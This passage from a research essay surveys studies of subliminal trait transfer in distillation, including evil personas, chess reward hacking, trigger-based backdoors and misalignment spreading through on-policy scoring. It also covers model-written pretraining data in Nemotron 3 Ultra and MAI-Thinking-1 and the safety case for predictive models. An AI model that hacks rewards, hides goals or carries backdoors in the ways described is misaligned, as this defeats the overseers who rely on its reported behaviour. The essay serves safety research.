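The step therefore has a positive component along the teacher's change, or at worst none. This holds for any prompts, including ones unrelated to the trait. If the student started from different weights, its outputs would differ from the teacher's for many other reasons, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

The calculation covers only teachers whose weights have changed. A teacher that differs from the student only in its system prompt has the same weights, so Δ is zero. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that in this case the prompt shifts the teacher's internal activations in a roughly fixed direction, and the student learns to add the same shift to its own. Adding the shift to an untrained model largely reproduced the trait, and removing it from the teacher largely prevented the transfer.

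Harmful traits can pass from teacher to student in the same way as animal preferences. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained students on unrelated output from a teacher they had induced to be evil. Students trained on 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 examples gave unsafe answers to 10.7%, 23.0% and 33.7% of 300 test prompts, respectively. A control student trained on data from an ordinary teacher gave unsafe answers to 2.0%.

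More data also made the inherited trait more specific. With 1,000 examples, a teacher that loved tigers might produce a student that favoured lions, and the intended animal stood out in only 2 of 16 cases. With 40,000 examples, it stood out in 14. In a related test, Dong and colleagues held the amount of training fixed and found that the trait still grew stronger with more distinct examples. A developer who checks a small pilot dataset could therefore miss a trait that appears at full scale.

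Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested a trait closer to reward hacking. They used a chess environment in which a model can beat the engine only by cheating, for instance by overwriting the board. An evolutionary algorithm searched for a steering vector that would make Qwen3.6-27B cheat, with a reward that combined games won and the severity of the hacking. With the vector added, the model tried to hack in nearly every game and won 90.6% of the time.

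This teacher produced 100,000 lists of numbers, and three copies of the original model learned to match the teacher's 32 most likely tokens at each position. These students hacked in 58.3% of games on average, against 10.9% for the original model. Students that learned from an unsteered teacher, or from teachers steered by random vectors, hacked in at most 7.3%. Each student was tested on only 64 games, but all three hacked in at least 50% of them. Of the subliminal experiments, this one comes closest to using a reinforced teacher, because a reward selected the behaviour. But the search did not change the model's weights, and it deliberately rewarded cheating.

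Dubiński and colleagues also transferred a behavior that depends on a trigger. They fine-tuned a teacher to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a female name. Students trained to match its probabilities on lists of numbers answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with female names and for none of the others. A student trained only on the numbers, without the probabilities, reached 17.0% at best and needed 50 times as many examples. Hidden traits therefore seem much harder to transfer through text alone, which matters because a company can usually get only text from a competitor's model.

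### Is the effect an artefact of LoRA?

Most of these students learned through LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights; the rank sets how many. Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning depends on LoRA. In one series, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves. The original model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals. The student did so in 20.8% at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32, 22.0% at rank 256 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect peaked at other ranks for other animals and did not appear at any rank for dolphins. When Nief and colleagues trained all the model's weights, the effect disappeared.

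The effect also depended on the wording around the question. The rank-32 student was trained with Qwen's default system prompt, and without that prompt its rate dropped from 50.4% to 12.9%. In tests with cats and eagles, Nief and colleagues switched on the added weights only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt, which restored most of the effect. They conclude that subliminal learning is too fragile to be a stable channel between models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* also reports subliminal learning only under low-rank training.

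Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found the effect without LoRA in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They fine-tuned every weight of Pythia-160M, a small open base model, with plain gradient descent, and an animal preference still passed from teacher to student. Lawrence Feng has argued on the forum LessWrong that the effect appears at every LoRA rank, given the right learning rate and enough data.

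Tang and colleagues also found transfer between models that differed in starting weights, training data, size or architecture, though it was usually much weaker. When teacher and student came from the same Pythia model, 97% of student runs ended with a stronger preference than any control run, and the median gain among those was 35.3 percentage points. When they differed in both starting weights and data order, 19% of runs did so, with a median gain of 0.8 points. A few runs gained far more, up to 61.1 points. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that had damaged the student's general language ability.

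These results may help explain why earlier experiments failed to find transfer. Cloud and colleagues found none between unrelated models, and Dubiński and colleagues found none when a Nemotron student learned from a Qwen teacher that was good at counting letters. The effect is usually weak between models, so it could easily go unnoticed in a handful of runs.

So subliminal learning does not require LoRA, but the null result for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct remains unexplained. That model is more than forty times the size of Pythia-160M and had already been instruction-tuned. Its teacher was given a system prompt, whereas the Pythia teachers had their weights changed, as a teacher trained with reinforcement learning would. Learning rates could matter too, since plain gradient descent worked on Pythia only at a much higher rate than the usual optimiser needs. Until someone varies these factors one at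 a time, it is hard to predict what would happen in a large model when all its weights are trained.

The signal is sometimes fairly simple. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in a biased teacher's lists, then generated new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. In Pythia, the random lists preserved between 40% and 92% of the transfer. In OLMo models with a billion parameters, they preserved between 5% and 36%, so more of the signal in those models lies in which numbers follow which.

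### When the student writes the text

A developer who distrusts a teacher's text could use on-policy distillation, in which the student writes all the text and the teacher only scores it. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this stops misalignment from passing to the student. The researchers made each teacher by fine-tuning an ordinary model on harmful answers in one narrow area, such as medical advice. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model as the student, using harmless prompts.

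The experiments compared three methods: fine-tuning on the teacher's text, matching the teacher's full probabilities on that text, and on-policy distillation. For the first two, a language model removed any misaligned answers from the teacher's text. Another set of runs used mathematics problems as prompts. The rates below are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and show the share of answers to medical and sports questions that were coherent but misaligned. The original model's rate was 6.7%, and the teachers averaged 83.3%.

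| Training method | General prompts | Mathematics prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's text | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Matching full probabilities on the teacher's text | 71.5% | 31.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% |

On general prompts, the student that never trained on the teacher's text became more misaligned than the one that did. Askin and colleagues checked whether the teacher's scores had merely amplified a few bad answers that the student already gave. They removed misaligned answers from the student's output before each update, which discarded 15% to 20% of the samples. The student became just as misaligned as without the filter.

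The student's misalignment depended more on which model scored the text than on who wrote it. In one test, the student matched the teacher's probabilities on reference solutions to mathematics problems, which no misaligned model had written, and its misalignment still rose to 21.8%. In another, with Qwen3-14B, a teacher misaligned on medical tutoring scored answers from a model misaligned on summarising sports texts. The student's average misalignment rate was 51.7%, almost the same as the 52.8% it reached when that teacher scored its own answers. When the two models swapped roles, the rate was only 12.8%. These results make it hard to judge a student by the provenance of its training text, because a record of who wrote the text would not include the model that scored it.

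Askin and colleagues also trained misaligned students with an aligned teacher, and misalignment fell close to its original level under all three methods.

Part of the on-policy signal is easy to find in the teacher's token probabilities. Tang and colleagues studied teachers with a preference for bears. Words related to bears appeared among these teachers' ten most likely next tokens more than a hundred times as often as among the untuned model's, though the text itself mentioned no animals. When the researchers excluded animal names from the loss, transfer dropped sharply, but some remained between copies of the same model. With no names excluded, the preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings.

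A student can learn a teacher's preferences and still behave quite unlike the teacher. In the collapsed run of Cui and colleagues, Qwen3-4B taught a smaller base model, and nearly all of the student's answers came to run to the length limit. To check whether the student had failed to learn, Cui and colleagues took a fixed set of its original answers and compared the tenth that the teacher scored highest with the tenth it scored lowest. During training, the student's probabilities shifted in favour of the high-scoring group. On their measure, the gap between the groups grew to about 26, compared with 0.07 in a successful run, so the collapsed student had fitted the teacher's preferences far more closely than the successful one.

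The problem was which answers the teachers preferred. Almost none of the long, repetitive answers that Qwen3-4B scored highly at the start were correct, and teachers with 8 and 30 billion parameters showed a similar pattern. In the successful run, the reinforced teacher gave higher scores to shorter, more accurate answers. A teacher's own writing is therefore a poor guide to how it will score text it didn't write. Cui and colleagues measured only performance in mathematics, so their reinforced teachers provide no evidence about whether misaligned traits transfer.

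### From prompted and fine-tuned teachers to reinforced ones

Among the teachers whose faults reappeared in a student, only o4-mini had both been trained with reinforcement learning and misbehaved without anyone inducing it to. Gemini and Claude were also trained with reinforcement learning, and fine-tuning Llama on even their harmless sequences made it leak more. But Dixit had no version of either model from before reinforcement learning to generate comparison sequences, so the extra leaks could have come from any part of the teachers' training or from the fine-tuning itself.

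The fine-tuned teachers are the better stand-ins for reinforced ones, because reinforcement also changes a model's weights. The calculation with Δ applies to any small change in the weights, whether a reward or harmful examples produced it, provided that the student starts from the same weights as the teacher did. Some pipelines meet that condition. Tencent fine-tuned its original pretrained checkpoint on a million traces from a model that had been trained from that checkpoint with reinforcement. Subliminal transfer has been strongest when the teacher and student share a starting point in this way. R1's Qwen and Llama students did not share one with their teacher.

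Tang and colleagues found that teachers with similar preferences could pass them on to students to very different degrees, depending on how the teachers had acquired them. The teachers learned to love bears from synthetic documents. Moving the relevant statements from the end of each document to the beginning left the teacher's preference about as strong, but much less of it transferred. Writing the statements in the first person strengthened the teacher's preference but weakened the student's. If details like these matter so much, there is little reason to expect a trait learned from reward to transfer at the same rate as one learned from documents.

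Researchers also gave their teachers unusually strong faults. Askin and colleagues' teachers were misaligned in most of their answers, and the chess teacher cheated in almost every game, while o4-mini cheated in about one answer in eighty. Other differences suggest that the experiments may understate transfer. Real distillation sets can be far larger, and they often cover the same tasks on which the teacher learned its habits. Dubiński and colleagues expect that this overlap could strengthen transfer, but they did not test it.

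Askin and colleagues cite a result from production pipelines in which removing the episodes of reward hacking did not remove the misalignment that followed. This is closer to the case of interest than the experiments with cat-loving teachers. A direct test would start with two copies of one base model and reinforce one with a verifier it can game and the other with a sound verifier. Researchers would then have both copies write traces for the same prompts, remove every visible hack, and train all the weights of a fresh copy of the base model on each set of remaining traces. Any difference between the two students would come from the reward, since everything else would be the same.

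## Pretraining data that contains the outputs of reinforced models

The test just described needs a base model that learned nothing from reinforced models during pretraining, and researchers can't assume they have one. DeepSeek found answers by OpenAI's models in ordinary web pages it had scraped, and other developers now add model-written text to pretraining data on purpose, sometimes trillions of tokens of it. In recipes published in June 2026, NVIDIA filled almost half of its corpus with such text, while Microsoft tried to keep it out altogether.

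### Nemotron 3 Ultra

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes an NVIDIA model with 550 billion parameters, of which 55 billion are active for any one token. NVIDIA pretrained it on 20 trillion tokens, using a broad mix for the first 15 trillion and a mix weighted towards high-quality sources for the last 5 trillion.

| Kind of data | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic web text | 32.7% | 26.2% |
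| SFT-style data | 14.7% | 17.1% |
| Ordinary web pages | 16.5% | 12.2% |
| Code | 16.1% | 16.1% |
| PDFs, mathematics, other languages and the rest | 19.9% | 28.3% |

Synthetic web text consists of web pages that a language model has rewritten. SFT-style data is prompts with responses, which developers used to save for fine-tuning. The two kinds make up 47.4% of the first phase, 43.3% of the second, and 46% of the total. Together they come to about 9.3 trillion tokens, more than Olmo 3's entire pretraining corpus.

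The true share is probably higher, because labels such as "code" and "wiki" don't separate human writing from model output. NVIDIA adapted Ultra's mix from those of two smaller models in the same family. For one of them, according to NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the company used Alibaba's Qwen3-32B to rewrite every Python file in its raw collection and to convert the files to C++. It used another Qwen model to tidy up English Wikipedia articles.

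NVIDIA's model card for Ultra (2026) lists the models that generated most of its synthetic datasets. Qwen3-30B-A3B did much of the rewriting and translating of web pages, and Microsoft's phi-4 cleaned or rephrased pages of mathematics and code. DeepSeek-R1 wrote 40 billion tokens based on competition mathematics, and QwQ-32B, an Alibaba reasoning model, wrote 28 billion based on a general web collection. OpenAI's gpt-oss models supplied programming material and, together with a Qwen model, 26 billion tokens of examples of models calling software tools. DeepSeek-V3, several Mistral models and NVIDIA's older Nemotron-4 are also listed. R1 and QwQ-32B were trained with reinforcement learning. The card gives only the names of the others, so finding out how far reward shaped them requires other sources on their training.

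After pretraining, NVIDIA trained Ultra on another 33 billion tokens to accustom it to long documents. It then ran SFT, largely on traces from other companies' models. Two versions of DeepSeek-V3.2 generated 3.7 million solutions to mathematics problems, and gpt-oss-120b generated programming-contest traces, of which 3.5 million remained after rejection sampling. NVIDIA then ran RLVR on all its task environments at once and trained the specialist teachers for on-policy distillation. It ran two rounds of distillation, and trained new versions of several specialists for the second round from the model produced by the first. To stop the software-engineering specialist from looking up the official fix for a bug, NVIDIA deleted all later commits from the code repository and blocked downloads from GitHub.

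The finished Ultra is a reinforced policy, but NVIDIA also released the base model. The base model is a predictor by its training loss, even though other models generated nearly half of its training data.

### MAI-Thinking-1

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* starts from the principle that "capabilities should be learned, not inherited". The model has about a trillion parameters, 35 billion of them active. Microsoft pretrained it on 30 trillion tokens of web pages, public code, books, papers and other human writing, with no text generated by language models, and tried to remove AI-written pages from the collected data. Midtraining used another 3.55 trillion tokens from the same corpus. Code makes up 54.6% of the pretraining mix and general web text 14.9%.

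Language models helped to choose this text but wrote none of it. To extract scientific content from web pages, Microsoft split each page into sections and had a model mark each section as "keep" or "remove". Qwen3-30B judged the quality of web pages about programming. Microsoft also set the proportions of the mix by how well small trial models predicted a collection of held-out texts, which included records of people working with earlier AI models. The mix therefore slightly favours text that helps predict such conversations. Choosing text in these ways is a much weaker influence than writing it would be.

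Microsoft tried to keep reasoning traces out of the base model's training data, and the model learned to reason through reinforcement. At first its only guidance was a prompt to think before answering. The model wrote up to 128 answers to each problem, and Microsoft trained it on problems it solved between 10% and 80% of the time. Depending on the task, the reward came from running code, an AI judge or a trained reward model. Microsoft made three specialist models this way: one for science and mathematics, one for agentic coding, and one for helpfulness and safety. It then fine-tuned a single model on their traces and finished with a short round of reinforcement. The final model scored 97.0% on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination.

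A model pretrained on human writing can still become a reinforced policy later in training, so keeping model-written text out of pretraining determines only what the base model is. But it does make the finished model easier to investigate. Microsoft chose the rewards that shaped its model's reasoning and can examine them for flaws. NVIDIA chose the rewards for its own reinforcement stages, but its base model also learned from the outputs of R1 and QwQ-32B, whose rewards DeepSeek and Alibaba designed.

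### What the different kinds of synthetic text carry

Most of the text counted in the 46% figure is human text reworded by a model, so the figure is not the share of Ultra's corpus that reward selected. Suppose a web page explains how to add 17 and 25. If a model rewords the page, the method and the facts are still the human author's. If it writes a question and a short answer based on the page, the model also chooses what is worth asking. If it solves the problem itself at length, adding the units, carrying the ten and checking the result, the strategy is the model's too.

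| Kind | Example from the Nemotron family | What the generator supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded human text | 2.1 trillion tokens of web text rewritten by Qwen3-30B-A3B | Wording, layout and emphasis |
| Questions and short answers | 35 billion tokens of factual questions based on Wikipedia | Also the choice of question and the form of the answer |
| Full reasoning traces | 31.7 billion tokens of science problems with worked solutions | Also the strategy for solving the problem |

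Developers reword text mainly because good text is scarce. In the talk *The Base Model is Dead*, Singh (2026) explains that training on several versions of a passage repeats the information without repeating the exact words. Singh, who leads pretraining at Arcee AI, used the method at web scale for the company's Trinity Large model. If the generator tends to produce tidy lists or confident summaries, the reworded pages will probably contain them too. Whether the pages also carry less visible traits is an open question, because none of the transfer experiments described earlier used rewritten web pages.

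To make the 31.7-billion-token set of reasoning traces, NVIDIA selected about 14 million advanced scientific documents and sampled from them evenly across topics. It showed each sampled document to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507, a reasoning model, and prompted it to write a difficult question inspired by the document. The same model then answered the question without the document. NVIDIA removed quirks specific to that model, limited the length, and kept 4.3 million examples. It does not describe checking whether the answers were right.

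Without such a check, the filter applies no reward of its own, so any influence from reward comes through the generator's weights. A habit that appears in 2% of the generator's traces will appear in roughly 2% of the training set, unless the length limit or the removal of quirks affects it. The rewritten Python files are the reverse case. Human programmers wrote the originals, but NVIDIA ran a program on every rewritten file to look for syntax errors and measure whether the code had improved. That program acts partly as a verifier, although the files are the mildest kind of synthetic text.

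Developers also select answers by agreement. NVIDIA's *Stage 0* documentation for Nemotron 3 Super, Ultra's smaller predecessor, describes about 3.5 million multiple-choice questions that Qwen3-235B wrote and DeepSeek-V3 answered by majority vote. This method favours the answers DeepSeek-V3 gives most often, whether or not they are correct.

NVIDIA does not break down its SFT-style data by kind, so the share of Ultra's corpus that is full reasoning is uncertain. The science set would be less than 0.2% of the 20 trillion tokens if the model trained on it once. All the SFT-style data makes up about 15%, but one large part of it ranges from simple questions and answers to long dialogues. The share of reinforced reasoning is probably between those two figures, well below the 46% for all synthetic text.

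### Does reasoning data in pretraining last?

NVIDIA includes SFT-style data because of experiments that Syeda Nahida Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues, most of them at the company, reported in *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025). They pretrained four 8-billion-parameter models from scratch on a trillion tokens each. One was trained only on general text. For the other three, reasoning data made up 20% of the mix. The first of these used a broad set of 336 billion tokens, uneven in quality, the second used 1.2 million carefully chosen examples with long traces, and the third used both.

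All four models then went through SFT on reasoning data. Two of them, the one with no reasoning data in pretraining and the one with both sets, also went through reinforcement learning with GRPO. The table gives average scores from the runs that used the long traces for SFT. The benchmarks change from stage to stage and get harder after pretraining, so the scores are comparable only within a column.

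| Reasoning data in pretraining | After pretraining | After SFT | After reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7% | 29.9% | 37.9% |
| Long traces | 55.0% | 37.3% | – |
| Broad set | 64.1% | 46.7% | – |
| Both | 64.1% | 51.0% | 56.7% |

After reinforcement, the model with both sets still scored almost 19 points higher on average than the model without reasoning data in pretraining. It scored 45.2% against 12.3% on the 2024 mathematics examination, but the scores were close on a test of graduate-level science, at 31.7% and 28.2%.

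Akter and colleagues also tried to help the weaker model catch up by doubling its SFT data. Its average rose to 34.0%, still below the 37.3% of the model pretrained on long traces alone. They conclude that fine-tuning can't replace early exposure. The comparison doesn't quite show that, because the other models had seen about 200 billion tokens of reasoning data in pretraining, and doubling a fine-tuning set of 4.8 million examples may add far less. The advantage could come from the quantity of reasoning data as much as from its timing.

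The poor result for long traces in pretraining may have a similar explanation. Filling 200 billion tokens from 1.2 million examples would take about 167,000 tokens per example, far more than a trace contains, so the model must have seen each example many times. Repetition brings diminishing returns.

In Akter and colleagues' experiments, adding the long traces to the broad set did not change the score after pretraining (64.1% in both cases), but after SFT the model that had seen them scored 4.3 points higher. Some of that difference may be chance, since there was only one model per condition. If the difference holds up, tests on a base model can miss an effect of its pretraining data that appears only after later training. Similarly, the student models in Countdown-Code hardly hacked until reinforcement began. Akter and colleagues measured only accuracy and instruction-following, so it is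 unknown whether a generator's bad habits last as well as its problem-solving does.

### Unlabelled AI text and the filters against it

Developers know which of their datasets contain synthetic text they added, but chatbot output that people have posted online carries no label. Microsoft's corpus includes web pages from as late as September 2025 and code from as late as June 2025, long after chatbots came into wide use, so keeping it human-only depends on the filter.

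Microsoft AI scored web pages with its own AI-text detector, inspected sites by hand to find those with large amounts of AI-written content, and removed them. It reports the effects of other steps in detail. For example, filters for policy violations, adult content and blocked sites cut 1.2 trillion crawled pages to 794 billion. But it does not report how many pages the AI-text filter removed or the detector's error rates. Removing whole sites also leaves AI-written posts on forums and blogs where most writing is human.

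The gap is larger for code, which makes up more than half of the mix. The steps Microsoft lists for GitHub include no detector for AI-written code. One filter removes generated files, but it recognises the output of conventional tools by file names and folders, so it would not distinguish a function that a programmer accepted from a coding assistant from any other.

NVIDIA has less reason to worry about stray AI text because it adds so much deliberately. Its model documentation includes a field for the tools used to identify synthetic data. There, NVIDIA lists a small filtering model, fine-tuned on content-safety data, that checks the quality of synthetic text rather than identifying which text is synthetic. The ordinary web pages in Ultra's corpus may therefore contain AI text beyond the 46% that NVIDIA added deliberately.

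How much gets past a filter depends on three numbers. Let a be the share of collected text that models wrote, r the fraction of it that the filter removes, and f the fraction of human text that the filter removes by mistake. The share of AI text in what remains is

a(1 − r) / [a(1 − r) + (1 − a)(1 − f)]

As a hypothetical example, if models wrote 20% of the text, and the filter removed 90% of the AI-written text and 5% of the human text, 2.6% of what remained would still be AI-written. In the 4.5 trillion tokens of general web text that Microsoft used, that would be about 115 billion tokens, more than three times the size of NVIDIA's set of science traces. If the filter removed only half of the AI-written text, the share would be 11.6%, or more than 500 billion tokens.

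The AI text that gets past the detector is also a biased sample, because it is the text that was hardest to distinguish from human writing. It should therefore look unusually human on the surface, whatever rewards shaped the model that wrote it. People also filter the text, since they tend to post answers they like or find useful. Both filters favour polished chatbot answers over raw reasoning traces, which most users never see in full. This text is therefore more likely to teach a base model how assistants talk than how a reinforced model searches for a solution.

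### When the names of the stages stop helping

If fine-tuning examples can make up a sixth of pretraining, the word "pretraining" no longer identifies the kind of data a model learned from. Singh makes this argument about the whole sequence of training stages. Pretraining used to supply broad knowledge, and post-training taught the model to present it in conversation. By Singh's figures, web text made up about 85% of the mix for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and 15% for MAI-Thinking-1, although the two companies may define web text differently.

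According to Singh, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 made reinforcement a major source of ability. Developers then began to choose pretraining data for how well it prepares a model for reinforcement, and they moved conversations, records of agents at work and long documents to ever earlier stages. They also did this to make the data change less abruptly between stages. Many large models consist of numerous sub-networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them, so an abrupt change in the data sends far too many tokens to some experts.

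Singh proposes to drop the stage names and ask only whether a model is learning from supplied text or from the outcomes of its own actions. This division is sensible for planning a training run, and it matches how developers now allocate computation. For example, Xiaomi's MiMo team reportedly uses about as much computation for post-training as for pretraining.

Singh's division has the same weakness as a guide to risk as sorting models by their loss, since it puts Ultra's pretraining and MAI-Thinking-1's on the same side. The stage names used to be at least a rough indication of who had written the data, because people wrote most pretraining data. Once that is no longer true, only a record of the data's provenance can show who wrote it.

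### From one model generation to the next

Each new model can learn from text that earlier models generated, and those models may have learned from older ones. NVIDIA used Nemotron 3 Super to generate chemistry problems and other post-training data for Ultra. Super had been pretrained on questions and answers from Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3. NVIDIA released Nemotron 3.5 Lightning in August 2026 and again lists synthetic code, mathematics, science and general knowledge among the pretraining data (NVIDIA, 2026).

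*Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, from the research organisation Forethought, discusses what else might pass from one model to its successors. Companies write rules for how their models should behave with the next few months' models in mind, but the behaviour could persist in far more capable successors. This could happen partly because of human factors, such as users' habits and companies' reluctance to reopen old decisions. It could also happen without any human choice, when one model's behaviour reaches the next through training data, which Forethought calls "direct inertia".

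One objection is that developers keep reasoning traces because they lead to right answers, and a correct proof is little evidence of its author's values. Companies presumably keep track of the few examples they choose for the values those examples show, and can replace them. Forethought responds by citing experiments like those in the last section, in which a teacher model's tendencies passed to its student even after the training data was filtered. It also cites the persona selection model, which holds that training a model to give a certain reply teaches it to be the sort of character who would reply that way. If so, a model trained on millions of its predecessor's answers would come to resemble the predecessor in general.

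Earlier models can also influence a new one through human writing, which a filter for AI text would not remove. People discuss Claude, Grok and ChatGPT online, and a new model may apply these descriptions to itself. Forethought cites experiments in which training on text about misaligned AI made models behave worse, though post-training mostly removed the effect. It acknowledges that AI Futures, a forecasting group, has argued against this kind of influence, but thinks later work has weakened some of the group's arguments.

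Forethought doesn't claim to know how strong direct inertia is. It expects companies to overcome this inertia fairly easily for specific, noticeable behaviours by writing training data against them, but to have more trouble with general attitudes.

A simple calculation suggests when an inherited habit would fade by itself. Suppose the habit appears in a fraction b of human text and a fraction hₖ of the text that generation k writes. The next model trains on a mix in which a share s comes from generation k and the rest from people. If the model fits the mix exactly, the habit's new frequency is

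hₖ₊₁ = s · hₖ + (1 − s) · b

and its excess over the human rate shrinks by the factor s with every generation. With s at 46%, a habit found in 10% of human text and 50% of the first model's would fall to 28%, then 18%, then 14%.

But a language model predicts text in context, and the share s differs between contexts. It may be small in ordinary prose. In reasoning traces it is close to 1, because hardly anyone has ever written out thousands of words of deliberation before replying to a request, so the habit barely fades there. Reasoning traces are also where a reinforced model's strategies appear. If each generation also goes through reinforcement that favours the habit, the habit becomes more common again before the model generates any text that its successor trains on.

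Microsoft opposes inheritance but relies on it within its own line of models. Whenever a reinforcement run broke down or a better base model became available, the company fine-tuned a fresh base model on traces from the earlier run and resumed reinforcement from there, a method it calls self-distillation. About a million traces were enough to match the earlier model's performance, and traces from several late checkpoints worked better than traces from the last one alone. The science and mathematics specialist went through more than one base model this way, so some of its reasoning originated in reinforced policies that Microsoft had already replaced.

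Both companies use the handover to remove bad behaviour. Microsoft can reject traces that show reward hacking before they reach the next model. NVIDIA audited its synthetic post-training data and found that some teacher models occasionally favoured particular political entities or promoted nationalistic narratives, in both their answers and their reasoning. It deleted every example that matched a list of telltale keywords and phrases. This search finds slogans and names, but it would miss the same views expressed in neutral language.

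## The safety argument for predictors, premise by premise

The base models of Nemotron 3 Ultra and MAI-Thinking-1 learned from very different authors under the same loss. Whether that difference matters for safety depends on why anyone thought predictors were safe. The fullest cases for them come from Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, and from Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. Put together, the argument has four premises:

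1. People wrote the text that the model learns to predict.
2. Training scores each prediction against a record and ignores what the prediction brings about, so the model gains nothing by steering events.
3. The model's conduct and ability therefore stay near the human range.
4. Dangerous characters appear in its output only when the prompt makes them likely, so careful prompting avoids them.

Neither work sets out the argument in quite these steps, and the two rely on human authors at different points. Cohen and Hutter's version requires the demonstrators to be human. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people who did would accept human extinction. An advanced imitation learner should imitate people well, and a model that seized control and let everyone die would be an extremely poor imitation of a person.

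Hubinger and colleagues' argument allows for some AI-written text in the training data, as long as the prompt makes a human the most likely author of what comes next. They prefer prediction to plain imitation because a predictor can produce what more capable people would write in circumstances that have never arisen, while there is no reason to expect a model that imitates particular people to exceed them.

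Three models make good test cases, and all of them count as predictors if we classify models by their training loss. The clone matches a reinforced policy's output probabilities on every prompt. The retrained checkpoint was pretrained on human text and then fine-tuned on a reinforced model's traces, much like the model in step 5 of Tencent's pipeline. The mixed base model had such traces in its pretraining corpus from the start, as Nemotron 3 Ultra did.

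### Human authorship

The premise that people wrote the training text is false for the clone. For the retrained checkpoint, it is true of the pretraining data but not of the fine-tuning set. For the mixed base model, it depends on the context, because people wrote much of the ordinary prose in the corpus but hardly any of the long reasoning traces.

A defender could answer that a reinforced model's text still derives indirectly from human text. Its base model learned from people, and reinforcement mostly makes some of the answers it could already give more likely. On this view, the clone is still imitating people, as they write when they perform well.

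That is fair for short answers but gets weaker as traces get longer. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the base model takes each correct step with probability 10%, so it writes the whole solution with probability 10⁻²⁰. If reinforcement raises the probability of each step to 95%, the model writes the solution 36% of the time. The trained model can then produce a solution that a model of human text would in practice never have produced, even if a person might take each step.

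Cohen and Hutter discuss a related worry, which they credit to David Krueger, that a learner might settle on "accomplish X optimally" because it is often a simpler idea than "accomplish X as a human would". They reply that a theory of a human dataset would be curiously cumbersome if it had people acting like people in most contexts and like perfect planners in a few. They add that nobody could build a dataset of only optimal plans, since people can't generally recognise which plans are optimal.

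Both replies depend on the demonstrators being human. Something like the cumbersome theory is true of the mixed base model's corpus, because people wrote most contexts but a model trained with reinforcement learning wrote the reasoning traces. A predictor that learns this difference will have a lower loss than one that doesn't. A verifier, where one is available, can also select successful answers that no person could have judged unaided.

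Still, Krueger's argument depends on planning so thorough that the planner takes over the world to make sure of X, and passing a verifier requires far less. Correct proofs contain no such planning. The mixed base model should therefore learn to pursue goals in reasoning contexts about as single-mindedly as the sources of its data did, since nothing in the data would train it to go further.

### A loss without consequences

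The premise that training ignores consequences holds in all three cases if read literally. Suppose a teacher model learned to switch off a failing test because doing so earned reward, and a student is trained on the teacher's output. The student's loss on the command that switches off the test depends on how probable it made that command, not on whether the test is off. But the student with the lowest loss issues the command exactly as often as the teacher did, because consequences had already shaped the data before the student's training began.

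Hubinger and colleagues write that a purely predictive model picks each output because it is the best prediction at that point, never to make later predictions easier. They add in a parenthesis that such a model would not turn the world into a supercomputer for making predictions unless it was predicting an agent that would. This exception matters little when the model predicts human authors, but it matters for the clone, which does nothing except predict an agent.

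Some protection remains. A student that only copies never tries anything new, so its training can't discover exploits that are missing from the record. In Countdown-Code, the students hardly hacked until their own reinforcement began. Cohen and Hutter's argument about hidden planners also applies to machine demonstrators. If a planner with its own goals formed inside an imitation learner and behaved well during training to survive, its only useful function would be to pass along the output of whatever part does the imitating. A constant signal could do the same, so gradient updates should gradually remove the planner. If they are right, the student is unlikely to acquire a hidden goal of its own. The argument doesn't apply to a goal that the student needs to reproduce to match its teacher.

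Hubinger and colleagues think deception is less likely in predictors for a different reason, the simplicity of their goal. A deceptive model has some other goal and does well in training only as a means to it. Training might favour such a model if the intended goal were complicated, as "satisfy human preferences" is. The goal of prediction is very simple once a model understands the world, so a deceptive model has less of an advantage. They also note that a model needs less knowledge of its own situation to predict web text than to act in the world.

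However, they warn that predicting people requires machinery for long-term planning, because people plan. Gradient descent could repurpose that machinery to serve the model's own goals, and reinforcement learning, which the clone's teacher has been through, makes this more likely.

Another weak point in the simplicity argument is what Hubinger and colleagues call the camera, the process that turns events in the world into training data. A predictor has to represent this process, and the more complicated it is, the smaller the predictor's simplicity advantage over a deceptive model. They therefore recommend keeping the camera as simple as possible. "Whatever appeared on these websites from 2015 to 2022" is fairly simple, but the camera is no longer simple once the corpus also includes machine rewrites and traces that passed a reward threshold, an AI judge and an agreement check. When developers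 fine-tune on outputs chosen for high reward, Hubinger and colleagues see no clear camera, and they consider the practice essentially the same as a reinforcement learning update.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) make a newer safety argument that puts stricter conditions on training. They reject the idea that predicting human text is safe in itself, because it plausibly leads a model to imitate human drives such as self-preservation. Their proposed predictor estimates the probability that statements are true. It treats most text as evidence that somebody made a claim, and the truth of that claim as a separate unknown. No training signal may reward or select a candidate model for the effects of deploying it, which rules out even choosing between saved checkpoints by errors measured after deployment. The dataset must also be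 neutral, meaning that nobody chose it to push the predictions in a particular direction.

Self-training breaks these conditions because the model's own outputs feed its updates. The retrained checkpoint seems to meet them as written, since no signal selects it for the effects of its own outputs, but a set of traces chosen by reward is hardly neutral. The mixed base model could comply if each trace entered training as a report that a certain model wrote it and a certain verifier passed it, but ordinary pretraining would treat the trace as text to continue.

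Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound:

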